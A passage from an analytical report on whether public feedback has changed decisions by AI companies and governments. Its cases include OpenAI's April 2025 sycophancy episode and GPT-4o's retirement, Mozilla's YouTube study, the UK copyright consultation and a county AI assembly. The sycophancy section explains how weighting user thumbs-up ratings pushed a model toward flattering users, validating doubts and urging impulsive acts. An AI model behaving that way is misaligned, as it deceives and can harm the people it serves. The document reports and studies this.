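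To check the scores, the team had the 685 returning participants and 297 new ones rank fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. Given two answers, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. The scores matched the group's combined ranking about 75% of the time. They therefore give a rough idea of what this group liked but predict any one person's preferences poorly.

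Such a test could help a change last, because anyone can run it again on a later model. But OpenAI presents the scores as a diagnostic and says that a low score isn't in itself evidence of a problem. Under the Democracy Levels framework, this use of the scores is at most level 1, because the company doesn't have to act on them.

### How user ratings helped make ChatGPT flatter people

Public feedback helped cause the sycophancy in OpenAI's April 2025 update, and other public feedback then helped fix it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the episode in unusual detail. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please people at the expense of honesty. In this case it included validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively.

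OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. A model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. These signals measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

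An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users rate them 5 and 9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer scores 7.4 and the flattering one 6.6. If they make up 40%, the honest answer scores 6.8 and the flattering one 7.2. Training would then push the model towards flattery, even though the main signal scores the honest answer higher.

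Ratings misled OpenAI again when it decided whether to release the update. In an A/B test, it gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their ratings and usage with other people's. The small group seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

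OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The complaints had become very public by then. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called it "a big story" and had heard from several journalists who wanted to cover it.

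Ratings and complaints probably conflicted because they measured different things. A thumbs-up rates one answer, and praise is pleasant the first time. It takes longer to notice that the chatbot praises everything. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on "short-term feedback".

The complaints probably affected OpenAI's decision to reverse the update, and the company thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this". But it was also monitoring usage and internal signals, so it might have reversed the update without the complaints, perhaps more slowly. The decision mattered because 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

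Some of the effects seem to have lasted. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a release over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. In March 2026 it still listed sycophancy among the behaviours it evaluates. It had also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but not to stop training on ratings. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes former OpenAI employee Ryan Lowe as saying that "including thumbs up data at all is risky".

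The episode gives some support to relying on specialists, because the expert testers judged the update better than the users in the A/B test did. But the company overruled the testers and withdrew the update only after a public embarrassment.

### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

A few months later, users fought to keep GPT-4o, the model involved in that episode. OpenAI had removed it from ChatGPT without a transition period when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 (Willison, 2025).

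Some people missed GPT-4o as a companion, but others had relied on it for work. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the backlash, describes users who had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their work around it. One called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business".

Altman soon replied on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and promised to restore the model for subscribers and track how many used it. By 12 August all paying users had it back, and Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

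Users had also begun to cancel their subscriptions, and *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) describes GPT-4o's return as a response to the backlash. OpenAI faced both complaints and departures, which the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice" and "exit". It is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the decision.

This is still the strongest evidence that the public has influenced an AI company's decision. OpenAI had already carried out its original decision, but reversed it within days and gave users' feedback as the reason.

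The victory was partial, though, because people who had campaigned for GPT-4o didn't always get it. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, reports that in late September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models mid-conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic, whichever model the user had chosen. Some of the campaigners valued GPT-4o most in those conversations.

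The victory was also temporary, as OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that the improvements users had asked for were now in place. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimates that 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users.

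The 0.1% figure understates how popular the model was among people who could choose it. OpenAI had restored it only for paying users, but the percentage appears to be a share of all users. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose the model, which is still a small minority.

Users protested again. During a live podcast with Altman in February, a host said that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. This time OpenAI went ahead. It gave two weeks' notice, which was better than the lack of any notice in August, but it is a stretch to call two weeks "plenty".

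Some users tried to build their own versions through OpenAI's developer service, which still offered GPT-4o. But Wu notes that on 17 February OpenAI removed the developer version that was updated to match the one in ChatGPT. The newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024 and lacked later changes to the model.

So the reversal lasted about six months. OpenAI says the feedback also "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendlier style and adjust the chatbot's warmth. This is plausible because those features address the complaint that GPT-5 was cold. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The style settings are more likely to last than any one model, since OpenAI can carry them over to the next.

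Wu analysed 61,846 posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. Besides asking for GPT-4o back, people wrote about changes in its behaviour while it was still available and about how a company should retire a model. OpenAI could have met some of these other demands without keeping GPT-4o for ever, for instance by announcing changes earlier. The posts come from people who joined a campaign, so they are a poor guide to what most users wanted.

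The campaign may not have served the public interest either. OpenAI said GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. If OpenAI was right, GPT-4o was harming some of the people most attached to it, and those people had the strongest reasons to demand its return.

### Mozilla's experiment on YouTube

Both of OpenAI's reversals followed a burst of public anger. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, collected public feedback on YouTube more systematically. Its browser extension, RegretsReporter, let people share the videos that YouTube recommended to them. Before that, users had told Mozilla alarming stories, including one in which children's videos about a cartoon train led to a compilation of graphic train wrecks.

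In 2022 Mozilla used the extension to test whether YouTube's feedback buttons work. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* reports that 22,722 volunteers took part. The extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos and randomly assigned people to groups. In four of the groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of its existing signals: "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or "remove from watch history". In the control group, pressing it sent nothing.

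Researchers then compared the videos people had rejected with those YouTube recommended later. According to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, assistants labelled about 40,000 pairs by similarity, and a machine-learning model trained on those labels assessed the rest. A recommendation counted as bad if it was too similar to a video the person had rejected.

YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" option prevented 43% of bad recommendations and "remove from watch history" prevented 29%, according to Popular Science's *Clicking 'dislike' on YouTube probably doesn't do much to customize your feed*. "Dislike" prevented 12% and "not interested" 11%. In the control group, about 23 in every 1,000 pairs were bad. If "Don't recommend channel" worked equally well everywhere, it would reduce that to about 13.

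This design shows what would have happened without the feedback, because the control group pressed the same button but it had no effect. Most evidence of influence lacks such a comparison. A company could use the same method on its own feedback tools and publish the results.

The extension also made feedback easier to give. People who saw Mozilla's button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos, compared with 37 among those who had only YouTube's controls. That difference wasn't statistically significant, because a few very active people made the estimate too uncertain. Among participants who gave feedback no more than 50 times, the rates were 50 and 23 per 1,000 videos, a significant difference. The button didn't noticeably reduce how much people watched.

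YouTube rejected the findings. According to *The 'You' in YouTube matters very little*, YouTube objected that Mozilla's method ignored how the controls work. YouTube also told journalists that it doesn't let the controls block whole topics or viewpoints because that could create echo chambers.

That is a reasonable reply to part of the study. Someone who rejects one Fox News clip about Justin Trudeau may still want to see others by the same presenter, though Mozilla gives such a recommendation as an example of a bad one. The reply is weaker for "don't recommend channel", whose meaning is plain. After people used it, about 0.1% of later recommendations still came from the channel they had rejected, compared with 0.4% in the control group. A few people may have gone back to the channel themselves, but Mozilla doubts that this explains every case.

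Individual clicks therefore had a small, measurable influence on what people saw. The study gave YouTube much better evidence than a thread of angry posts, but the company publicly disputed it, and that response doesn't suggest that the study influenced YouTube's decisions.

### What would count as a success for Weval

Community-written tests on Weval can reveal faults in models, as the election questions from Sri Lanka did, but developers don't necessarily change their models in response. The best evidence of influence would be a developer saying it changed its training because of a particular test. Developers rarely explain individual improvements in that much detail, so outsiders will usually have to infer influence from the scores.

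A better score alone doesn't show that public results influenced a company, because new models tend to improve at most things. Suppose a model's score on the Sri Lankan questions rises from 0.50 to 0.70 after the results appear. If its score on similar questions about a country that nobody had tested publicly rises from 0.50 to 0.68, the publicity can explain at most a small part of the improvement. If the second score stays at 0.50, influence is much more likely. A group could make this comparison by writing a second set of questions and keeping it private.

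However, a developer could train its model on the published questions, which would raise the score without helping a voter who asked something slightly different. The group would also need new questions about Sri Lanka to tell whether the model had learned about the country's elections or only the answers to the published questions.

### What the successes have in common

The table compares the main requests for change by how visible the complaints were, how hard the remedy was and what the company stood to gain or lose. The last three columns involve some judgement.

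| Request | Visible complaints | Difficulty of the remedy | Commercial interest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a disability-rights principle to Claude's constitution, 2023–24 | None needed | Low: one more principle | Slight | Adopted |
| Withdraw the flattering ChatGPT update, April 2025 | Widespread | Low: restore the previous version | Protecting its main product | Done within days |
| Restore GPT-4o, August 2025 | Widespread | Low: the model still existed | Keeping subscribers | Done within days |
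| Clarify the rule on political content, 2025 | None needed | Low: new wording | Slight | Adopted |
| Allow erotica, 2025–26 | Support in a survey | High: age checks and safe training | Small gain, large risk | Shelved |
| Keep GPT-4o, February 2026 | Loud, from a smaller group | Moderate: maintain an old model indefinitely | Few users left | Refused |
| Make YouTube's feedback buttons work better, 2022 | A study and press coverage | Probably high: change how recommendations work | Possible loss of viewing | Findings disputed |

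The only thing all four successes share is an easy remedy. Visible complaints and commercial interest seem to explain how quickly a company acts better than whether it acts. OpenAI responded to angry customers within days, while the two changes that came out of surveys took months and attracted little attention. The disability-rights principle shows that a company will sometimes accept a suggestion even when nobody is angry and the company has little to gain, at least if the suggestion is easy to adopt.

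The comparison between August 2025 and February 2026 is especially useful because users demanded the same thing of OpenAI both times, that it keep GPT-4o. By February, most of the people who might have cancelled had moved to newer models, and OpenAI would have had to maintain GPT-4o indefinitely. The remaining users were at least as determined, but OpenAI had much less to lose by refusing them.

Seven cases can't prove a rule, particularly when five of them involve OpenAI. They are also only the cases that somebody noticed. Developers may fix many small faults in response to ordinary feedback without announcing it, and they certainly receive many complaints that never become news. The pattern does fit OpenAI's weaker response to the "spiritual delusions" reported in 2025, which had no such easy remedy.

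If the pattern holds, people who want to influence an AI company should ask for something specific that it can do quickly. That advice suits a hospital whose note-taking product makes errors, but it is much less useful to anyone who wants a company to slow down, give up a profitable feature or share control, because those requests inherently require the company to sacrifice a lot. People who never subscribed also can't put pressure on the company by threatening to cancel.

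## Has public input changed what governments do about AI?

Governments consult the public about AI more formally than companies do, and they often publish the responses, so outsiders can compare what people asked for with what officials did. The two usually don't match well. The strongest apparent success is in the UK, where ministers gave up a plan to loosen copyright law for AI developers after creators objected, but most respondents still didn't get the law they wanted.

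### Three calls for comment

Aaronson and Moreno compared consultations in Australia, the United States and Colombia. For each, they asked how and when the government approached the public, what background material it provided, whether it tried to reach a broad range of people, who responded, and whether there was evidence that officials used the responses.

Australia's consultation was on a discussion paper about safe and responsible AI, and Colombia's was on a draft roadmap for adopting AI ethically. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency, asked about the risks and benefits of letting developers publish the weights of powerful models. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model responds, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model.

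| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for comment | June–August 2023 | February–March 2024 | 29 January–6 February 2024 |
| Responses | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Largest groups | Individuals 36%, firms 24% | Individuals 74%, firms 9% | Academics 58%, private sector 25% |
| What officials published | A response linking concerns to planned measures | A final report with no details of the comments | A final roadmap, six days after the deadline |

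The Australian percentages cover only the 447 submissions that the government made public.

Colombia gave people nine days to comment and announced the consultation on social media only five days before it closed. At least one respondent had trouble finding the draft. The US agency asked 52 detailed questions, and most people answered one or two. Australia made more effort, holding a virtual town hall for 345 people and 11 smaller meetings. Australians may also have been paying more attention, because during the consultation an official inquiry reported on Robodebt, an automated scheme that unlawfully pursued welfare claimants for debts.

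Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments changed its policy in response to the comments. This seems hard to reconcile with their account of Australia, where officials said that submissions had influenced the creation of a temporary expert group to advise on AI safeguards. Perhaps an advisory group is too small a change to count as policy. The group operated only until 30 September 2024, though the government also promised to explore a permanent body.

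Australia still did better by the standard of the participation spectrum because it explained how the comments had influenced its plans, a modest expectation that the United States and Colombia didn't meet.

### What documents can't show

Official documents don't reliably show whether public input changed a decision. A government can credit the public with changes it had already planned, or use an idea from a comment without saying where it came from.

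Colombia is an example of the first difficulty. Its final roadmap states that citizens' feedback had improved it, and the ministry told Aaronson and Moreno by email that it had incorporated relevant contributions. But the final version kept the draft's structure and content and didn't identify any changes that came from the consultation. The ministry could have read the 73 responses in six days, but it would hardly have had time to rethink a national plan.

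The American case shows the second difficulty. In *Talking to a Brick Wall*, an earlier study of the same NTIA consultation, Aaronson (2025) criticises officials for collecting comments without engaging with them. That is a fair criticism of how the agency treated people. But most respondents seemed to support open models, and the agency's final report advised against restricting them for the time being, so the commenters got roughly what they wanted. The agency might have reached the same view without them, especially as some large technology companies also favoured open models.

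It's also unclear whether the agency should have followed the comments. Most commenters who identified themselves were people with a direct stake in the subject, such as engineers and computer scientists. Aaronson cites a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people in which 23% supported "open sourcing powerful AI models", 47% were opposed and 30% didn't know. If officials had done what most commenters wanted, they would have gone against the 47% who were opposed.

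### Does Congress follow the public's attention?

Another way to look for influence is to check whether politicians start talking about a subject after the public does. Daniel Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about five million public tweets about AI with messages about it from members of the US Congress between 2017 and early 2021. Schiff sorted the messages by whether they concerned the economics, ethics or geopolitics of AI, then tested whether changes in the public's messages predicted later changes in the politicians'.

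Politicians' attention to AI in general did follow the public's. But when Schiff separated the subjects, this held only for discussion of the economy. Public discussion of AI's ethical implications had no comparable effect. Politicians may find it easier to campaign on jobs and growth than on complaints about biased algorithms.

This is evidence about attention, not changes in law, since members of Congress can post about AI without voting on anything. A news story could also prompt both groups to post, with ordinary users reacting faster than politicians' offices. The messages also date from before ChatGPT, when AI was a much less prominent political issue. The study's most useful lesson is that politicians may be selective, so the public can get their attention without getting it for the concerns it cares about most.

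### The UK's copyright plan

In December 2024 the UK government asked for views on how copyright should apply to AI training. Developers who copy protected works in the UK generally need the owner's permission, except for non-commercial research. Ministers set out four options and said they preferred the last.

| Option | Effect on AI training in the UK | Support through the online portal |
|---|---|---|
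| 0 | Keep the law as it is | 7% |
| 1 | Strengthen copyright and require licences in all cases | 88% |
| 2 | Let developers copy works they can lawfully access | 0.5% |
| 3 | The same, unless the owner has opted out | 3% |

These figures come from the UK government's progress statement *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The remaining respondents didn't choose an option. The government received over 11,500 responses, and about 80 officials read them all without using AI.

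Some sources say that 81%, not 88%, wanted licences in all cases, because there are two official counts. The 88% covers only the 10,112 people and organisations that used the portal. In its later *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the UK government also tried to include the preferences of about 1,400 respondents who replied by email. This second count gives the 81%, and puts support for the existing law at 10% instead of 7%. The difference matters little, because developers would need permission under both options, which together had 95% support in the first count and 91% in the second.

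Neither figure measures British public opinion, because people choose whether to respond to an open consultation. Most responses came from the creative industries, and over 3,000 used templates that campaigners had distributed. Most technology companies that responded favoured one of the two new exceptions. The government acknowledged that the large response from creators partly explained the result.

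In March 2026 ministers announced that they no longer preferred option 3. The report gives the strong views in the consultation as one reason, along with gaps in the evidence and rapid changes in AI and in other countries' laws.

The content of the responses seems to have mattered as well as their number. Respondents using one template argued that an opt-out would be worst for small creators, who were least likely to use it. Trade bodies made similar points, and the Creators' Rights Alliance called it "impossible" for individuals to opt out large volumes of work. The government accepts in its own analysis that if opting out proves difficult, small businesses and individual creators are more likely to lose control of their work, because they have fewer resources. If officials had discarded the form letters as duplicates, they would still have seen this argument, but they would have known less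 about how many creators shared it.

### Creators, Parliament and the economy

The consultation was only part of the pressure on ministers. Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026), a law firm's article, credits a "well-coordinated campaign" by high-profile rights holders. Musicians released an album of recordings of empty studios and performance spaces, which was much harder for ministers to overlook than a musician's answer to an online form. According to IPWatchdog's *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License Copyrighted* (2025), the album's 12 track titles together read, "The British Government Must Not Legalise Music Theft To Benefit AI Companies."

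Parliament also made the issue hard for the government to ignore, because copyright became a major subject of debate while a data bill was going through both Houses. *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026), by another law firm, Slaughter and May, describes the compromise that ended the dispute. The government agreed to publish a report on AI and copyright and an economic assessment of all four options by 18 March 2026. Ministers therefore had to defend their plan in public by then or abandon it. They had already admitted that stating a preference was a mistake.

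The plan was also hard to defend on economic grounds. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the required economic assessment, gives only illustrative costs and benefits for the plan and lists areas that need more evidence. Large AI companies told the government that they mostly train their models outside the UK, and a new British exception might not persuade them to move. Creators would lose licence income if few owners opted out, while developers would gain little if many did, which is why several developers opposed option 3 and wanted an exception with no opt-out.

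So the government would have angered a popular industry for an uncertain benefit, and the companies it hoped to help were unenthusiastic. Ministers might well have accepted that anger if the assessment had shown that billions of pounds in new investment were likely.

Public input probably still changed the decision. Ministers had announced a preference, respondents attacked it on specific grounds, and ministers gave those objections as a reason for dropping it. This is better evidence than there is for any of the three countries Aaronson and Moreno studied. But nobody can separate the effect of the responses from the effect of the wider campaign, since many of the same people were behind both. Parliament's deadline and the weak economic case probably made the campaign much more effective.

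The creators' victory was mostly in blocking a change to the law. The UK government didn't adopt option 1, which the great majority chose. Most respondents also wanted developers to disclose what they train on, but ministers proposed only to develop best practice with industry and keep the case for legislation under review. The existing law stays in place while the government gathers evidence. The government has ruled out reform until it is confident that it would meet its aims, which leaves room for another exception later.

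### Drivers' pay data in Colorado

A smaller American campaign shows how people can use pooled data to obtain a new law. FairFare, a project that collects rideshare drivers' pay records, worked with a drivers' union in Colorado. Over 18 months, 45 drivers shared records of more than 76,000 trips (Calacci and colleagues, 2025, *FairFare*).

The tool calculates the take rate, the share of a passenger's payment that the company keeps. If a passenger pays $40 and the driver receives $26, the take rate is 35%. Drivers often couldn't work this out because they didn't know what the passenger had paid.

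Union organisers told the researchers that the data helped influence the wording and passage of Colorado's Senate Bill 24-75, which became law in 2024. The law requires companies to disclose more about their operations, including what the passenger paid and what the driver received. Such influence on legislation is close to what supporters of aggregated reporting hope for.

The evidence of influence comes mainly from the organisers, who have an interest in believing their data mattered. They had also been campaigning and lobbying, so the bill might have passed without Fairfare. It is easier to believe that the data influenced the bill's wording than that it helped the bill pass, because the law deals with the same missing information that the drivers had tried to collect.

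Forty-five volunteers are a poor sample of Colorado's drivers, so their estimate of the average take rate could be far from the true figure. This mattered less because the union was asking companies to release the figures, and a legislator who doubted the drivers' estimate had a reason to support disclosure.

### An assembly in Snohomish County

Both campaigns began with people who had something to lose. In 2026, Snohomish County, Washington, tried to hear from a broader group by holding a citizens' assembly on how the county government should use AI.

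The idea for the assembly came partly from journalism. Reporters had used public records to show that officials in local cities were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), from the local radio station KNKX, says the reporting caught the attention of Councilmember Nate Nehring, who sponsored a resolution supporting the assembly.

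Organisers wrote to thousands of residents and chose a demographically representative group from those who replied. Each member received $500, and the organisers provided childcare. Over three weekends in May and June, members questioned experts, reviewed a list of the AI tools the county already used and drafted recommendations. The list surprised some members, and one asked why they were there if the county was already using these tools.

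*Assembling in the Age of AI*, an announcement by the think tank New America, gives the number of assembly members as 40. KNKX and Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*, both reporting from the assembly, give it as 29. The smaller number is probably right for the final vote, because one proposal received 79%, which matches 23 votes out of 29 but no whole number of votes out of 40.

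Under that proposal, the county would use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments or types of job. It needed 80% approval, so if all 29 members voted, it failed by a single vote. The final report still lists it among the proposals with "broad support".

The assembly approved 35 of more than 50 proposals. It wanted staff to disclose when they use AI to answer emails, humans to make all final decisions, and residents to have legal recourse if the county leaks their data. It also proposed a human oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees, which would sort AI systems by risk and decide how to audit them.

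The members had less control over the agenda than over the votes. Jessica Rhodes, a school behavioural specialist, complained that facilitators were "very dismissive" when people raised the environmental effects of data centres. The organisers replied that they had to focus on what the county controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote their own environmental recommendations, which the facilitators eventually agreed to include as an appendix.

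The members also didn't hear from county employees, because the county executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. Nehring had suggested sending some IT staff. The executive's decision made it harder for officials to steer the assembly, but it also meant that members couldn't ask the people who would carry out their proposals what was practical.

### What the county has done since

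Members of the civic assembly presented their report to the Snohomish County Council on 8 July. The council recognised their work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*), but there is no sign so far that it has adopted any of the 35 recommendations. Before the presentation, Councilmember Jared Mead had said that the council probably couldn't adopt them all, and that it would be "a disappointment" to file them away.

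Five months is a short time for a county to write new rules, so the assembly may still succeed. But the council promised only to consider the recommendations seriously. The assembly cannot make the council act, unlike the binding assemblies that some reformers propose.

At about the same time, in June, the county council imposed an emergency pause of at least six months on data centre development (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*). Nothing in the reporting links the pause to the environmental concerns that members raised. The council may have been responding to the same worries among other residents.

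Mead said that most elected officials, including himself, had little idea how government was using AI. The assembly has already had one modest effect, which was to bring the county's list of AI tools to the attention of residents and reporters and make it a subject the council had to discuss. This hasn't yet changed a decision, but it could matter later.

### Which proposals governments adopt

Research on older forms of participation gives some idea of which recommendations the county is likely to accept. *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018) traced what happened to 571 proposals from local participatory processes in Spain. The proposals were not about AI, but the situation was similar because residents made them and local officials decided whether to carry them out.

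Officials were more likely to carry out proposals that came from a well-run process or from participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how to spend public money. The proposals themselves mattered more than the process. Officials were less likely to carry out a proposal if it was expensive, challenged existing policy or had little support within the municipality.

On that evidence, Snohomish County is more likely to tell staff to disclose AI-written emails than to set up and fund an oversight board with real authority. A disclosure rule would cost very little and few people would object to it, while a board would give outsiders a say over how county departments work.

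Selective adoption also makes success rates hard to interpret. If the council adopted 20 of the 35 recommendations, but staff had already planned 15 of those and the other five were trivial, the assembly would have had almost no influence. One difficult change, such as creating an oversight board that could stop the county from using a faulty system, might matter more than all 20.

### Elections as another route

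Voters can replace an official who ignores them. The US midterm elections of November 2026 tested how much this helps on AI policy. Candidates from both parties campaigned on issues such as job losses and the effect of data centres on electricity bills, and Democrats won control of both houses of Congress.

The election result doesn't clearly show what voters think about AI. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from Transformer, a publication that covers AI politics, found little sign that AI decided votes, apart from some local contests and ballot measures. A voter worried about AI has to choose between candidates who also differ on taxes, immigration and abortion. Officials can learn much more about what people want changed from specific feedback, such as a complaint that a benefits system keeps losing claimants' documents, than from votes.

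Elections can still change policy without settling any one issue. According to the same analysis, strong AI legislation had become much more likely, partly because campaign groups that favour AI safety had done well while those backed by the industry had done badly. Politicians will have noticed which groups' spending failed. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Any bill would still need the signature of President Trump, whose office was not up for election.

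Feedback and elections can reinforce each other. A legislator who fears losing votes has a reason to read the public's complaints, and those complaints can show what the law should require. Elections do less for people who can't vote in them, such as children and the many users of American AI systems who live abroad.

### When input moved policy

Public input had the clearest effect when it reached people who could make the government act, or raised something they already cared about. British creators had allies in Parliament, which forced ministers to account for their plan, and Colorado's drivers had a bill that legislators could pass. People who commented on Colombia's roadmap had no comparable help, and officials finished the document within a week. The families in Allegheny County were in a similar position because no one with authority over the risk-scoring tool had to answer their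 objections.

Asking for something limited also helped. The British creators stopped a change in the law but did not get a stronger law. Colorado's drivers won disclosure, which doesn't by itself raise anyone's pay. AI companies, too, are readiest to grant requests that are easy to carry out. Leaving a law alone is usually easier for a government than writing a new one, so people who want to block a policy start with an advantage over those who want to create one.

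Officials' own doubts also mattered. UK ministers couldn't show that their plan would bring much investment, so they had little to weigh against the objections. Detroit's council seems to have had fewer doubts when it renewed its facial recognition contract.

These conditions are drawn from a handful of cases, and the successes are probably easier to find than the failures. The conditions suggest that public influence will be uneven. Musicians and authors have trade bodies, lawyers and famous supporters, and the Colorado drivers had a union. People wrongly scored by a welfare agency usually have none of these. Even if someone combined their reports, they would need an organisation to take up their case, or a law that obliges the agency to respond.
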